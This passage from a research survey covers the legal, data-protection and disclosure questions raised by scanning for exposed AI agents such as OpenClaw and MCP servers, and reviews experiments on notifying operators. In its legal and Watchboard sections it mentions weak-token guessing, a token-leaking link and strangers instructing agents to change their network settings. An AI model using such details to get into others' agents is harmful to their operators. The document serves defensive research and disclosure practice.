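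Portugal published its newer rule on 4 December 2025, in the decree that brought NIS2 into Portuguese law. The rule can exempt even unauthorised access and interception of data from punishment if the researcher acts solely to identify vulnerabilities and strengthen security, according to ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025). Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* stresses that researchers must immediately disclose vulnerabilities to the national centre. The decree also requires them to report to the system's owner, forbids any gain beyond normal professional pay, and exempts them only if they comply with data protection law. Within ten days of the repair, they must delete the data they obtained.

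The Latvian draft is weak in a different way, because it makes protection depend on whether the tests endanger the system rather than on how much care the researcher took. A careful researcher could therefore lose protection by crashing a fragile server. *Policy Pulse* objects that this rule "protects the research that turned out fine". The draft also covers only organisations that Latvia's cybersecurity law regulates, and leaves the criminal law unchanged.

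Germany's 2024 draft of a comparable law lapsed when the governing coalition collapsed. The next coalition promised to give researchers legal certainty. According to Computer Weekly, CyberUp, a campaign to reform the British Act, lists Germany and the United States among countries that have secured legal protection for security professionals. That description is generous, at least for the United States, where the protection is a policy that prosecutors apply to themselves.

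Publishing without contacting operators therefore puts a researcher at a legal disadvantage in Belgium and Portugal, but not under the American policy. A safe harbour matters only when the researcher has done something that would otherwise be an offence, so someone who has read only stored records usually doesn't need one. But a researcher who tested agents in Belgium and never wrote to anybody has given up the main defence available there.

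These duties seem to have been designed for one researcher who finds a flaw in one organisation's system. Someone who finds 3,000 open agents can hardly identify every operator within a day. The obvious step would be to report the whole list to the national centre within the time limit, but it is untested whether that satisfies a duty to inform operators whom the researcher can't identify.

### When an address identifies a person

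The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which means information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Whether an IP address is personal data depends on who holds it and what else they can find out.

The leading case on whether IP addresses are personal data is *Breyer*, decided by the EU's Court of Justice in 2016. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to government websites keeping their visitors' IP addresses. The addresses were dynamic, so they changed from time to time, and only the internet provider knew who had used each one. The Court held that such an address is personal data for the website's operator if the operator has legal means it could reasonably use to identify the visitor. Means that are illegal or would take disproportionate effort don't count. German law apparently let website operators seek the identifying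 information through the authorities after a cyberattack, so the test could be met.

A researcher who scans the internet is in a different position, because nobody has attacked them and the telephone company won't tell them who its customers are. For that researcher, a bare address on a home network may not be personal data. But scan results seldom contain only addresses. A certificate or hostname may include a surname, and an agent's front page may show its owner's name. Such a record is personal data even if the telephone company never identifies the customer. If the operator is a company, the GDPR doesn't cover data about the company alone.

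In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court held that whether coded data is personal data for a recipient depends on whether that recipient can reasonably identify the people. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, replaced their names with codes, and given the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court also held that the Board, which could identify the people, had to judge its duty to inform them about recipients from its own position when it collected the data.

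The Court also recalled that impersonal data can become personal when its holder passes it to someone who has the means to identify the person, and that the data is then indirectly personal for the holder too. Most readers of a list on a public website can't identify anyone from an address, but internet providers know their customers, and employers or acquaintances may recognise a hostname. A publisher of full addresses on home networks should therefore assume that the GDPR applies, although no court has applied these cases to a list of exposed AI services.

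In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of the *SRB* test into the GDPR, so that information would not count as personal data for an organisation just because somebody else could identify the person. The case law remains the guide unless Parliament and the member states adopt the change.

If the GDPR applies, a researcher may still be able to publish on the basis of a legitimate interest, such as improving security. The processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interest must outweigh those of the people concerned. A count or a national total is easy to justify because it identifies nobody. A list of full IP addresses is much harder to justify, since readers can understand the scale of a problem without it. Exemptions for journalism and academic work vary by country.

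Under the GDPR, someone who gets personal data from a source other than the person it is about must also normally notify that person within a month, or by the time they first disclose the data to another recipient if that is sooner. This duty does not apply where giving notice is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, particularly in research, but the researcher must then take other steps, such as publishing the information about the processing. The required notice covers the use of the data and not the security flaw, but a researcher with enough information to send it could usually tell people about the flaw too.

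Publishing a search query is legally safer than publishing its results. The query Censys published for OpenClaw, for example, contains no addresses, although anyone with an account can use it to get a list of them. The scanning service would then supply the personal data and would need its own legal justification. This distinction is somewhat formal, and no court has tested it.

The GDPR may not apply to researchers based outside the EU, because it covers them mainly if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. One scan of a server probably isn't monitoring a person, but daily scans that show when someone's home machine is switched on come closer to it.

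### Searching, listing and prompting

Searching stored scan data carries the least risk under hacking laws, because the researcher sends nothing to the operator. In Amazon's case, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that receiving information from a website through someone else's computer is not, by itself, entering the website's computers. A researcher reading Censys's records seems to be in an even stronger position, since Censys scanned the systems before the researcher searched its records. The researcher's remaining duties come from the service's terms and data protection law. The risk under hacking laws may be higher if the scanning service obtained the records unlawfully, for instance by logging in to file servers. German law punishes people who acquire such data to enrich themselves or harm someone, which ordinary research doesn't aim to do.

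Listing an open agent's tools means sending requests to the operator's machine. In the United States, hiQ v. LinkedIn gives reasonable support for doing this if the agent responds to anyone, but the ruling was preliminary and concerned web pages that people had deliberately made public. In Britain, whether the access is an offence depends on whether the operator consented and, if not, whether the researcher knew that. The minimum offence set by EU law probably doesn't cover access that infringes no security measure, though Belgium's offence might.

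The legal position changes completely if the agent asks for a token. A researcher who gets into a stranger's agent by typing the letter "a", which Cruz found OpenClaw would accept, has guessed a password, even though the password is weak. The hiQ judges treated getting around a password requirement as a clear example of unauthorised access, and German courts would very likely agree.

Prompting the model is riskier than listing its tools, even with no login, because the visitor is using the machine as well as reading from it. hiQ copied pages that LinkedIn would have shown to anybody, without making LinkedIn's computers write new ones at LinkedIn's expense. The CFAA's fraud offence requires an intent to defraud and excludes cases where the only thing obtained was computer use worth no more than $5,000 in a year, so a researcher's test question falls well outside it. California's wider definition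 of access is a more realistic risk. British law expressly counts using a program as access to it, and it would be difficult to argue that a hobbyist who exposed a model server by accident had consented to strangers running it. None of these countries has a reported appeal decision on prompting someone else's exposed model.

An agent adds a further difficulty because it may hold credentials for other systems. Suppose a researcher asks an agent that has no login to summarise its owner's latest email, and the agent opens the mailbox with the owner's password. If the person who directs an AI tool is the one who accesses a computer, as the judges reasoned in Amazon's case, then the researcher has entered a password-protected mailbox without its owner's permission. Unlike Amazon's customers, who had their own accounts and a right to use them, the researcher has no account or right of access, so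 the agent's lack of a login would probably be a poor defence.

A single large survey can involve all of these laws. The Ollama servers that SentinelLABS and Censys found were in 130 countries, and each country decides what its hacking law covers. Reporting to the Belgian centre does not protect a researcher under British law if they also prompted servers in Britain.

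## Disclosure to vendors, notice to operators and publication

Researchers who survey exposed systems often write that they practised responsible disclosure. They may mean that they told the vendor, who can change the software, or the operators, who can update their copies, turn on a login or disconnect the machine. Or they may mean that they told the public, which includes attackers and any operators who read security news.

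A researcher can tell the vendor, notify operators or publish without doing the other two. Someone who reports a bug to a package's maintainer may never contact the hundreds of people running it, and a company can announce thousands of open agents without telling the vendor anything new. Which of these a researcher does can also matter legally, because the Belgian and Portuguese safe harbours require a report to the operator.

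### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

The established way to tell a vendor is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Its two main reference texts are ISO/IEC 29147, an international standard on how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories, and a guide by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which also covers researchers and go-betweens. The usual course is as follows:

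1. The researcher reports the flaw privately, with enough detail for the vendor to reproduce it. If the vendor is hard to reach, or many vendors share the flaw, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can pass the report on.
2. The vendor checks that the flaw is real and decides how serious it is.
3. The vendor writes and tests a fix while both sides keep quiet, a period known as the embargo.
4. On an agreed date, the vendor releases the fix and publishes an advisory listing the affected versions. The flaw usually gets a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue.
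5. Operators install the fix.

Researchers normally set a deadline so that a vendor can't keep a flaw secret by doing nothing. The most common limit is 90 days, which Google's Project Zero team made popular, while CERT/CC's default is 45. If the vendor misses the deadline, the researcher may publish anyway.

The embargo makes sense because one party can repair the flaw for everyone. Until the vendor has a fix, publishing the flaw would help attackers more than operators, most of whom could do little about it. Once the fix is out, secrecy protects operators much less, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find out what changed, so operators need to hear about the fix quickly. If the vendor meets the deadline, Project Zero holds back technical details for another 30 days, which gives operators time to install the fix.

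The procedure also depends on the vendor having time to read the reports. OpenClaw's article on its security work, *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, counts 1,309 advisories filed on GitHub between 10 January and 30 April 2026, or about twelve a day. The project published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 marked critical. OpenClaw made these judgments itself, and a vendor has some interest in finding reports invalid. But even if a fair number of the judgments were wrong, maintainers would still have had to read hundreds of invalid reports to find the real ones.

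### A flaw the vendor could repair

CVE-2026-25253, the best-known OpenClaw flaw, went through this procedure in days. A crafted link could make the control panel send the operator's stored token to an attacker, according to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), a copy of the official advisory in an open database of software flaws. The attacker could then use the token to run commands through the agent.

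A researcher at the security company depthfirst found the flaw in late January and reported it to OpenClaw. According to depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)*, the project's team fixed it quickly, and someone else had independently reported the same bug. Embargoes have limits because when two honest people can find a flaw at about the same time, an attacker may have found it too.

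The fixed version, released on 29 January, asks the operator to confirm before the panel connects to a new address. NVD's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, appeared on 1 February, and the advisory on 2 February. The University of Toronto dates the first public disclosure to a SecurityWeek article of 3 February, but the entry and the advisory were already public by then.

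OpenClaw had released an update, but each operator had to install it, and depthfirst also advised them to replace any token that might have leaked. A week after the advisory, most operators had probably not updated, judging by the old names on their control panels.

Notices to the operators of exposed agents would not have reached everyone at risk. The flaw also affects agents that listen only on the loopback address, as GitLab notes in its advisory database. Scans can't find those agents, so publication was the only practical way to reach many of the operators who needed the update.

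That works only if the published account is right. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, which appeared the day after the advisory, describes the flaw as an unprotected page from which any visitor could download the agent's stored keys, but the advisory describes no such page. An operator who believed Hunt.io's version might have closed the port, skipped the update and remained vulnerable.

### An agent its operator left open

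An agent with no flaw in its code can still be exposed if its operator turns off the login and puts it on a public address. There is no patch to wait for, and only the operator can close the agent. If there are 5,000 such agents, up to 5,000 operators have to act.

A 90-day embargo achieves little for exposed agents. It normally gives a vendor time to finish a fix, but some operators will never close their agents, so waiting doesn't eventually make publication safe. An embargo could still be useful if the researcher uses it to contact operators, but the right length then depends on how long the notices take to arrive, not on how long a fix takes to write.

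The vendor may not regard the report as valid. In OpenClaw's article, one example of what its maintainers call false positives is the complaint that "this dangerous opt-in mode is dangerous". A report that some operators have switched off their logins would very likely get the same answer. The vendor has a point, since the software is doing what the operator told it to do. But thousands of people are still in danger, and the researcher has no vendor who considers the problem a bug.

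Vendors can still influence configuration somewhat by preventing the program from starting in an unsafe state, as OpenClaw now does if it would listen on a public address without a login. This protects new and updated installations, but not a copy that nobody has updated since January. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla makes a similar case for MCP, comparing it with Elasticsearch and Redis, two databases that once accepted network connections without a password. Padilla wants the standard MCP software kits to require a login unless the developer turns it off, and hosting platforms such as Vercel to warn customers before they publish a server that lets anyone run commands.

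These proposals give researchers someone useful to notify besides the operators. A hosting platform can warn thousands of customers at once, and a vendor who learns that many people have made the same mistake may conclude that the default setting is the problem.

The vendor and the operator of an online service are often the same company. Many of the MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues tested in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* give access to a commercial product, and the product's vendor runs the server. One report to the vendor can therefore lead to a fix for all its customers, who don't have to install anything. This makes coordinated disclosure even better suited to such services than to software that people download.

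### What the surveys did

Surveys of exposed AI services differ considerably in whom they notified. The Shadowserver Foundation separates notice from publication most fully. In November 2026 it began daily scans for 15 AI frameworks that automate hacking, some of which security teams use legitimately. According to Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026), the public dashboard shows totals by country but no individual addresses. Shadowserver sends the addresses in free daily reports to those responsible for the networks.

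The table compares this with the main surveys of model servers, MCP servers and OpenClaw.

| Survey | Known recipients | When | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unveiling the Landscape*, 2025 | Does not say | Does not say | Total, search queries, research data |
| Censys on OpenClaw, 2026 | Readers | On publication | Total, search query |
| Hunt.io, 2026 | Readers | On publication | Totals for each fingerprint |
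| SecurityScorecard, 2026 | Readers | On publication | Totals, icon hashes, live dashboard |
| Cruz, 2026 | Readers | On publication | Total over 13 days, method |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | Affected vendors; one company with an open customer database | Before submitting the paper | Totals, disguised examples, CVE numbers |
| Padilla, 2026 | Software maintainers, through 68 advisories | Before releasing each advisory | Totals, three named packages, two testing tools |
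| Shadowserver, 2026 | Those responsible for the networks | Daily | Totals by country |

"Readers" means only that the company published its results, and "does not say" means only that the paper names no recipient. In either case, the researchers may still have contacted someone. Companies sometimes pass lists to national response teams without mentioning it, and a researcher may have promised the recipient confidentiality.

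*Unveiling the Landscape* is the vaguest about disclosure. In its ethics section, the researchers promise coordinated disclosure of sensitive findings "when appropriate" but don't explain when disclosure was appropriate. The survey covers 15 programs, so they would have had at most 15 vendors to contact about weak defaults, but a vast number of operators.

Zhou and colleagues wrote to vendors by email and through vulnerability-reporting platforms. Each report explained the flaw and how to reproduce and fix it. Several vendors confirmed the reports, and the work led to nine CVE numbers. One concerns the company that had left its customer database open, and seven concern servers that let a stranger register a false destination for login codes.

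The paper disguises the names of the servers in its examples, but it also prints several of the CVE numbers, and a public CVE record normally names the product. Readers can therefore probably identify the servers, so the disguise protects operators less than it seems to. Printing the numbers does little harm if the vendor has already repaired the flaw.

The same paper counts 3,233 MCP servers that anyone could use without a login. Zhou and colleagues checked only the sample that turned up the customer database and left the rest to future work. They therefore notified the vendors of faulty login systems, but probably not most operators of servers with no login, even though the open servers would rank as more dangerous. This is partly explained by the reporting procedure, since the faulty login systems had someone to receive a report and the open servers often had only an address.

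Padilla gives the fullest account of disclosure in this literature, but misreports what Zhou and colleagues disclosed. The comparison in *Exposed by Design* lists their disclosures as "None", and the paper states that their study reported no flaws to vendors. Zhou and colleagues describe the vendor reports and the CVE numbers in their own paper.

### Sixty-eight advisories

Padilla filed the 68 advisories on GitHub, which notifies the maintainer of the affected code. Each advisory lists the package and its affected versions, steps to reproduce the flaw, a severity score and a recommended fix. When the paper appeared, 19 were public and 49 were still under embargo.

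Those numbers don't fit the paper's description of the embargo. According to the ethics section, every flaw had at least 90 days before any public disclosure, but Padilla describes only about ten weeks (70 days) of active research. This is probably because, according to the methods section, an advisory could also become public once the maintainer had acknowledged it. Publishing early is normal when a fix is ready, but an acknowledgement alone is a weaker reason because a maintainer can confirm a flaw weeks before repairing it.

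Where private reporting wasn't available, Padilla opened an issue in the project's repository and marked it as a security matter. Anyone can read the issues in a public repository. An issue that only asks for a private contact reveals little, but one that describes the flaw discloses it to the vendor and the public at the same time, leaving no embargo period.

A report to a maintainer may not reach the operator. Many MCP developers run their own packages, so they are both maintainer and operator. Other people may also have installed the package, and they depend on the maintainer to publish a fix, which they then have to notice. Padilla found that some maintainers had abandoned projects that remained online, so messages to them about those servers were probably wasted. Padilla doesn't say whether anyone separately notified the operators of the 414 tested servers.

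The advisories also cover only part of what the tests found. The paper reports weak or missing authentication on 380 servers. For most of them, the fix would be for the operator to add a login, which filing an advisory against a package does not achieve.

Padilla released both of the project's tools as open-source software, one for finding MCP servers and one for testing them. Developers benefit from being able to test their own servers. But 49 advisories were still under embargo, and anyone who ran the tools against the same servers had a fair chance of rediscovering the unpublished flaws. Delaying the release, or first releasing a version without the modules that had found those flaws, would have been more consistent with the embargo.

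### The Watchboard

The OpenClaw Exposure Watchboard, which appeared on the discussion site Hacker News at the beginning of March 2026, is a public website with a separate entry for each agent. Its entries reveal information about particular operators, which a count does not, and readers can see that information without running a search query themselves.

AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* describes a list of 250,586 agents. Each entry showed the agent's address and port (both masked), its location and network, whether it required a login, whether it was active, whether credentials had leaked, and which known flaws applied. Later descriptions of the site give higher totals.

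Accounts differ on whether the Watchboard masks addresses. When the list had about 224,000 entries, ClawKit, a site with guides for OpenClaw users, wrote that each entry showed the live address. ClawHub's *Exposure Sentinel*, an add-on that searches the Watchboard for a given address, handles both complete addresses and ones with the last of their four numbers hidden. It gives the list's size as roughly 335,000 entries.

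The Hacker News discussion helps explain this. According to frontpage, which mirrors the site, one participant counted 2,241 pages. At 100 entries a page, that is also about 224,000 entries, so ClawKit was probably describing the Watchboard as it was around the time of the discussion. Another participant objected that the Watchboard linked directly to the agents, and others had clearly opened some of the links. Most likely, the list began with working links and its owners masked the addresses soon afterwards, perhaps because of the objections.

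Hiding the last number of an IP address barely hinders an attacker, because a scanner can check all 256 possibilities in seconds. It also makes it harder for operators to tell whether their own machine is listed. A partial match may be someone else's agent at a nearby address, particularly on the crowded networks of cloud providers. GeoDataViewer's *OpenClaw Exposure Map*, a public map of a similar dataset, shows 13,784 agents hosted by one Baidu company and 11,473 by one Tencent company.

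*Exposure Sentinel* also labels an address "safe" if it isn't on the list. The Watchboard could have missed an agent at that address, and an operator who trusts a mistaken "safe" label is worse off than one who never checked.

The Watchboard describes its purpose as "defensive awareness" and tells operators to turn on authentication, take their agents off the public internet and install updates. Some Hacker News participants suspected that the list was filled with invented data to advertise the paid service it promotes. Their reasons were that the next-page button didn't work, many Chinese entries had emojis in their names and nearly every entry in Latin script was called "Assistant". The names are weak evidence that the data was invented, because people do put emojis in their agents' names and "Assistant" could be a default name. Some participants opened entries and were asked for a token,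 so those entries led to either real control panels or convincing imitations.

Those requests for a token also suggest that the list was less dangerous than it looked. One participant reported that every entry they had tried needed a token before it would do anything. That is a small, informal sample of more than 200,000 agents, but it fits Censys's finding that most exposed agents had a login. An attacker would look for the agents without one, and the Watchboard marked them. It sorted agents by whether they had a login, leaked credentials or known flaws, which saved attackers more work than a bare list of addresses would have.

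Defenders of the list replied that attackers could compile it themselves. One said that a new server they had set up began receiving dozens of requests a second within five minutes of getting its certificate. This is believable, but the requests were for the administration pages of older web software, so they don't show that anyone was already looking for every OpenClaw agent. Another participant answered that the list still made it easier to get started, which seems right, since the established scanning services often require an account to search.

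The participant who had objected to the links proposed leaving a private message on each open agent instead. The messages would reach the operators who most needed them, since only agents without a login would accept them. But sending them would mean prompting thousands of strangers' agents, which carries legal and practical risks. Another participant wondered whether an agent could close its own exposure if told about it. It might, but an agent that changes its network settings on a stranger's instructions would presumably also follow a stranger's instructions to expose itself.

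The Watchboard did warn some people. MyClaw's *🦞 OpenClaw Instances Widely Exposed*, a newsletter for OpenClaw users, reported that a website cataloguing exposed agents (very likely this one) had led the Chinese blogger ruanyf to tell readers to check their installations. But such a warning doesn't need a list of individual agents. UCAS's *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, a checklist from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, shows users how to check whether OpenClaw is listening on all network interfaces, and tells them to set a token of at least 32 random characters and replace their keys. Operators can follow it without knowing whether anyone has listed their machines, and it gives attackers no addresses.

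The strongest argument for publishing individual records is that an operator who ignores general advice may act after seeing their own machine listed. A website could keep that benefit and avoid most of the risk by showing each record only to visitors who connect from the address it describes. Shadowserver does something similar by sending addresses to those responsible for the network. Both methods would miss some operators, but so does a public list, which helps only people who know it exists and think to look themselves up.

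## Whether notifying operators works

Notices get some operators to fix their systems, but not many. The controlled experiments covered websites, servers and industrial equipment. In most of them, notices raised the share of recipients who fixed the problem by 2 to 13 percentage points, but for one kind of problem they had no measurable effect. The main obstacle was usually getting the message to someone who could act on it, which may be even harder with AI agents.

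### From an address to a person

Suppose a hobbyist runs OpenClaw on a rented server and has left it open to everyone. A researcher who finds it has an IP address and a port, and most ways of tracing the hobbyist from those lead to the hosting provider.

The search for an operator usually starts with the IP address's registration record, which anyone can look up through WHOIS or its successor, RDAP. For a rented server, the record normally lists the hosting provider, not the hobbyist renting it.

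Even a record that names an organisation may be wrong. *‘I’m the mess that you wanted’* (Angelova, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues, 2026) compared public registration data with the addresses that 292 Dutch municipalities had reported to their own response team. Of the addresses that the public data linked to a municipality, 63% weren't on the municipalities' lists. Some of those lists were probably incomplete, and some of the public data was years old, but a researcher who trusted the data would often have written to the wrong organisation. The public data also failed to link 42% of the listed addresses to a municipality, mostly because it named an internet provider or a shared IT centre instead.

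Most mass notices go to the abuse mailbox, an address in the registration record for complaints about spam and attacks. An open agent hasn't attacked anyone, so the provider's staff may decide the message isn't their concern. *Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale* (Li, 2019), a dissertation that reprints several notification experiments, mentions two recipients who objected to this use of the mailbox. Staff who take the notice seriously still have to identify the customer and forward it, and the researcher usually can't tell whether they have.

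If the agent has a hostname, the researcher can also try to contact the domain's owner. The domain's registration record may give an email address, though many records hide it. The researcher can also try conventional mailboxes such as security@ and webmaster@. Some websites publish a security.txt file, a short text file at a standard location that tells people where to report flaws. These options aren't available for a bare IP address, and on a shared platform such as Vercel, the domain belongs to the platform, not to the person who put the agent there. An operator who publishes a security.txt file has probably also turned on the login, so exposed agents are likely to lack the file. The conventional mailboxes are unreliable too. For *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues wrote to thousands of website owners, and 85% of their first emails to such mailboxes bounced.

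National response teams often have to go through the hosting provider too. Some countries don't have a team, and others have one that does little with reports from strangers. In an earlier experiment, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues sent lists of vulnerable websites to 20 national teams (*Hey, You Have a Problem*, 2016). Eighteen reacted, but ten of those never opened any of the detailed reports.

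The Shadowserver Foundation sends free daily reports of exposed, vulnerable or infected machines to network owners who sign up and show which addresses they are responsible for. National response teams can get the reports for their whole country. A researcher who gives Shadowserver a reliable fingerprint for exposed agents therefore doesn't have to find thousands of contacts. Daily reports also suit agents that come and go quickly, because a new one can be on the next day's list. But a hobbyist running an agent doesn't own the network, so the report goes to the hosting provider, if the provider has signed up, or to the national team, and one of them has to forward it.

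Large providers may not open vulnerability reports. In the 2016 experiment, the five providers with the most vulnerable websites (2,082 in total) opened none of the reports.

### What the controlled experiments found

To measure the effect of a notice, researchers scan for a problem and randomly divide the people responsible into groups. They write to some groups, leave one alone as a control, and keep scanning. The control group is essential because many operators fix their systems without a warning, and many systems disappear.

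The best-known experiment followed Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let strangers read parts of a server's memory. The flaw became public on 7 April 2014 and was heavily publicized. Three weeks later, more than 200,000 servers were still vulnerable, excluding devices such as routers that their owners often couldn't repair. On 28 April, researchers wrote to a random half of the abuse contacts for these servers. Eight days later, 39.5% of the contacts in that half had begun to patch, compared with 26.8% in the other half. The second half then received the notice, and within a couple of weeks about 57% of both halves had begun to patch.

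All 17 recipients who answered a follow-up survey already knew about Heartbleed and had tried to deal with it, so the notices can't have worked by telling them about it. When asked why machines were still vulnerable, they mostly said that they didn't control those machines directly or that their own scans must have missed them. The useful part of the notices was probably the list of addresses, which a news article can't provide.

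However, the 39.5% is the share of contacts that patched at least one server, and each contact was responsible for dozens on average. The researchers also left out about 30,000 servers at Amazon because Amazon doesn't manage the machines its customers rent, so the experiment didn't cover hobbyists who rent servers there.

Li, Durumeric and colleagues tested which kinds of notice work best in *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016). They sent notices about three problems: industrial control systems that anyone could reach, servers whose firewalls blocked strangers on IPv4 but let them in on IPv6 (the newer kind of internet address), and machines that attackers were using to magnify floods of traffic. They varied the recipient, the length and, for some countries, the language.

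A detailed email in English, sent directly to the abuse contact, worked best. Two weeks later, three times as many of these contacts had acted on exposed industrial systems as in the control group. For the firewalls, the figure was 2.4 times as many, but that comparison is weaker because the researchers felt obliged to notify everyone and used the weeks before the notices as their control. The improvement was about 11 percentage points, and even with the best notices, no more than 18% of contacts had fixed anything. The notices about traffic floods had no significant effect.

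Going through response teams worked much less well than emailing contacts directly. After two days, 6.8% of the contacts who received the detailed email about industrial systems had acted. The figure was 1.7% when the researchers wrote to national teams and 1.0% when they asked the American team, US-CERT, to pass the information on. Li suspects that US-CERT didn't pass it on, and one national team confirmed that it had received nothing.

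Stock's two experiments dealt with websites. The first ran for about a month in 2016 and the second for six weeks in 2017. Averaged across the different kinds of notice, the results were:

| Problem | Websites notified | Fixed after notice | Fixed in control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known WordPress flaws, 2016 | 35,092 | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| Unknown flaws in a site's own scripts, 2016 | 740 | 12.6% | 2.2% |
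| Exposed code repositories, 2017 | 8,160 | 24.1% | 13.0% |
| Known WordPress flaws, 2017 | 12,442 | 16.5% | 14.2% |

WordPress is a popular program for running websites, and its developers had already released updates that fixed these flaws. Most attentive owners had installed them, so many of the remaining sites were probably neglected. A letter to an owner who no longer maintains their site is unlikely to achieve much.

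The owners had not known about the script flaws, so they had little reason to fix them without being told. The repair rate for these flaws was almost six times as high among notified sites as in the control group, but the groups were small and luck exaggerated the difference. Nine of the notified sites, and none in the control group, used the same faulty script from an outside supplier, and a single repair fixed all nine.

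The exposed code repositories are the closest parallel to an open AI agent. In both cases, the software may be working as designed, but the operator has left something public, often by mistake. Both can contain passwords and keys. The owner of a repository has to change a setting on the server to close it. Notifying the repositories' owners raised the repair rate by 11 percentage points, close to the results for exposed industrial systems and for Heartbleed. The similarity of these results gives some reason to expect about the same effect for open agents, if the notices reach their operators about as often.

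### Where the messages get lost

In 2016, someone opened the detailed report for only 5.8% of the 35,832 websites that Stock's team had tried to warn. When the team emailed conventional mailboxes about WordPress flaws, every address it tried bounced for half of the sites. For 19% of the WordPress sites whose registered owners the team wanted to contact, the domain record contained no email address.

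For one group in the 2017 experiment, the researchers put an image in the email that told them when somebody had opened it. The owners of at least 490 of the 1,548 websites with exposed repositories opened the message. Only 129 of them read the full report, but 96 of those fixed the problem. Among owners who opened only the email, 24% closed the repository, nearly twice the rate in the control group, so a notice should explain the problem and the remedy in the message itself.

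Spam filters caused some of the losses. The researchers could confirm that someone had opened the email for only 10% of the sites that used Google's mail servers, compared with 37% of those using smaller providers. A security message from an unknown sender with a link in it also looks a lot like a scam. Li and colleagues had some of their notices translated into German and Dutch, thinking this might help, but the translations did worse than the English originals. A few recipients said they had suspected phishing because they didn't expect an American university to write to them in their own language.

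*Make notifications great again*, a study of large-scale notices, lists the same problems (no identifiable recipient, distrust, misunderstanding) and notes that they increase with the number of messages. Other ways of contacting owners don't seem to solve this. Stock and colleagues tried telephone calls, letters and social media to reach owners who hadn't responded, and found none of them more promising than email.

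Reminders help a little. In the 2017 experiment, the gap between notified owners and the control group grew from 7 to 11 percentage points after a reminder two weeks later, but a further reminder added nothing. In *You've Got Vulnerability*, a second notice sent a month after the first had no effect. One reminder seems reasonable, but more probably won't help.

Most people who reply are grateful. Li counts 93 human replies to the 2016 notices about networks, four of them negative. But on the second day of the 2016 website experiment, a hosting provider threatened to sue the researchers' university. Other providers forwarded the warnings to their customers and said they would take down any website that wasn't fixed quickly. Stock and colleagues had to contact those providers to clear up the misunderstanding.

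### Giving the recipient a reason to act

The providers' threats were clumsy, but unlike a researcher, a provider knows who the customer is and can make the problem hard to ignore. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied quarantine, in which the vulnerable system stays cut off until its owner repairs it. They thought it could be more effective than mass notices, where it is difficult both to reach the right person and to get them to act.

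For an open agent, quarantine would also protect the operator immediately, even if the operator never read a message. But a mistake by the researcher would do more damage, because a wrong fingerprint would cut off someone who had done nothing wrong. Even a correct fingerprint might take down a small business's website that shared a server with the agent. Blocking only the agent's port until the operator responds would avoid most of this harm, but it wouldn't work for agents that share the standard website ports with other software.

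Warnings can work well when they come through a channel the recipient trusts. Google can message the owners of hacked websites through Search Console, a free service where owners register to see how their sites appear in its search results. Li's dissertation covers 760,935 hacking incidents from 2014 and 2015. Owners cleaned up their sites in over 75% of cases when Google could reach them directly, and in 43% when Google only put a warning next to the site in its search results.

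Registered owners are surely more attentive than average, so the direct messages don't explain all of that difference. The owners also had a strong reason to act, since Google was warning visitors away from their sites. Still, a vendor of AI software could create a similar channel by showing a warning in the control panel whenever the agent is open to the internet. The vendor wouldn't need anyone's email address, but the warning, like a safer default, wouldn't help with copies that nobody updates.

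### Campaigns without a control group

Public bodies and companies also notify operators without running an experiment. Censys worked with the US Environmental Protection Agency to secure hundreds of exposed control panels at water facilities. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns organisations whose exposed systems have flaws that ransomware gangs are known to use. Withholding warnings from a control group would be hard to defend when an exposed system might run a town's water supply.

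Without a control group, however, nobody can tell how many of the later repairs the warnings caused. In the 2016 WordPress experiment, a quarter of the owners fixed their websites after a notice, but the control group showed that nearly all of them would have done so anyway. The problem is worse for systems that disappear quickly. In Padilla's scans for *Exposed by Design*, 41.6% of MCP servers disappeared in three days, so someone who emailed all of their operators and scanned again three days later might report success even if every message had gone to a spam folder.

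An uncontrolled campaign can still provide good evidence if the change is large and sudden enough. Kührer and colleagues told response teams and vendors about 9 million servers that attackers could use to magnify floods of traffic, and within seven weeks 90% of the vulnerable servers were gone, according to Stock and colleagues. So many servers are rarely fixed that fast without prompting, so the campaign very likely helped, though it's unclear which warnings mattered or how much publicity contributed. Li's team later sent notices about the same general kind of problem, with no measurable effect. One likely explanation is that the earlier campaigns had already reached most of the people willing to act.

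The water campaign also had advantages that a researcher with a list of AI agents lacks. It involved a government agency responsible for water, whose messages a water company can't easily ignore. If such a campaign succeeds, that is good evidence for involving a regulator where there is one, but much weaker evidence that people who installed an assistant in their spare time will act on emails from a stranger.

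### A rough estimate for AI agents

The Heartbleed experiment gives a starting point for estimating what notifying the operators of open agents could achieve. Suppose a researcher finds 1,000 open agents, each with a different operator, and notifies every operator. Notices raised the repair rate by 12.7 percentage points in the Heartbleed experiment, so the same effect would lead 127 more operators to act than if none were notified. If 41.6% of the agents vanish before the notices arrive, 584 remain, and the number of extra repairs falls to about 74.

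The table shows how the result changes if the website experiments supply the effect instead:

| Effect taken from | Extra repairs per 1,000 agents | If 41.6% vanish first |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, 2014 | 127 | 74 |
| Exposed code repositories, 2017 | 111 | 65 |
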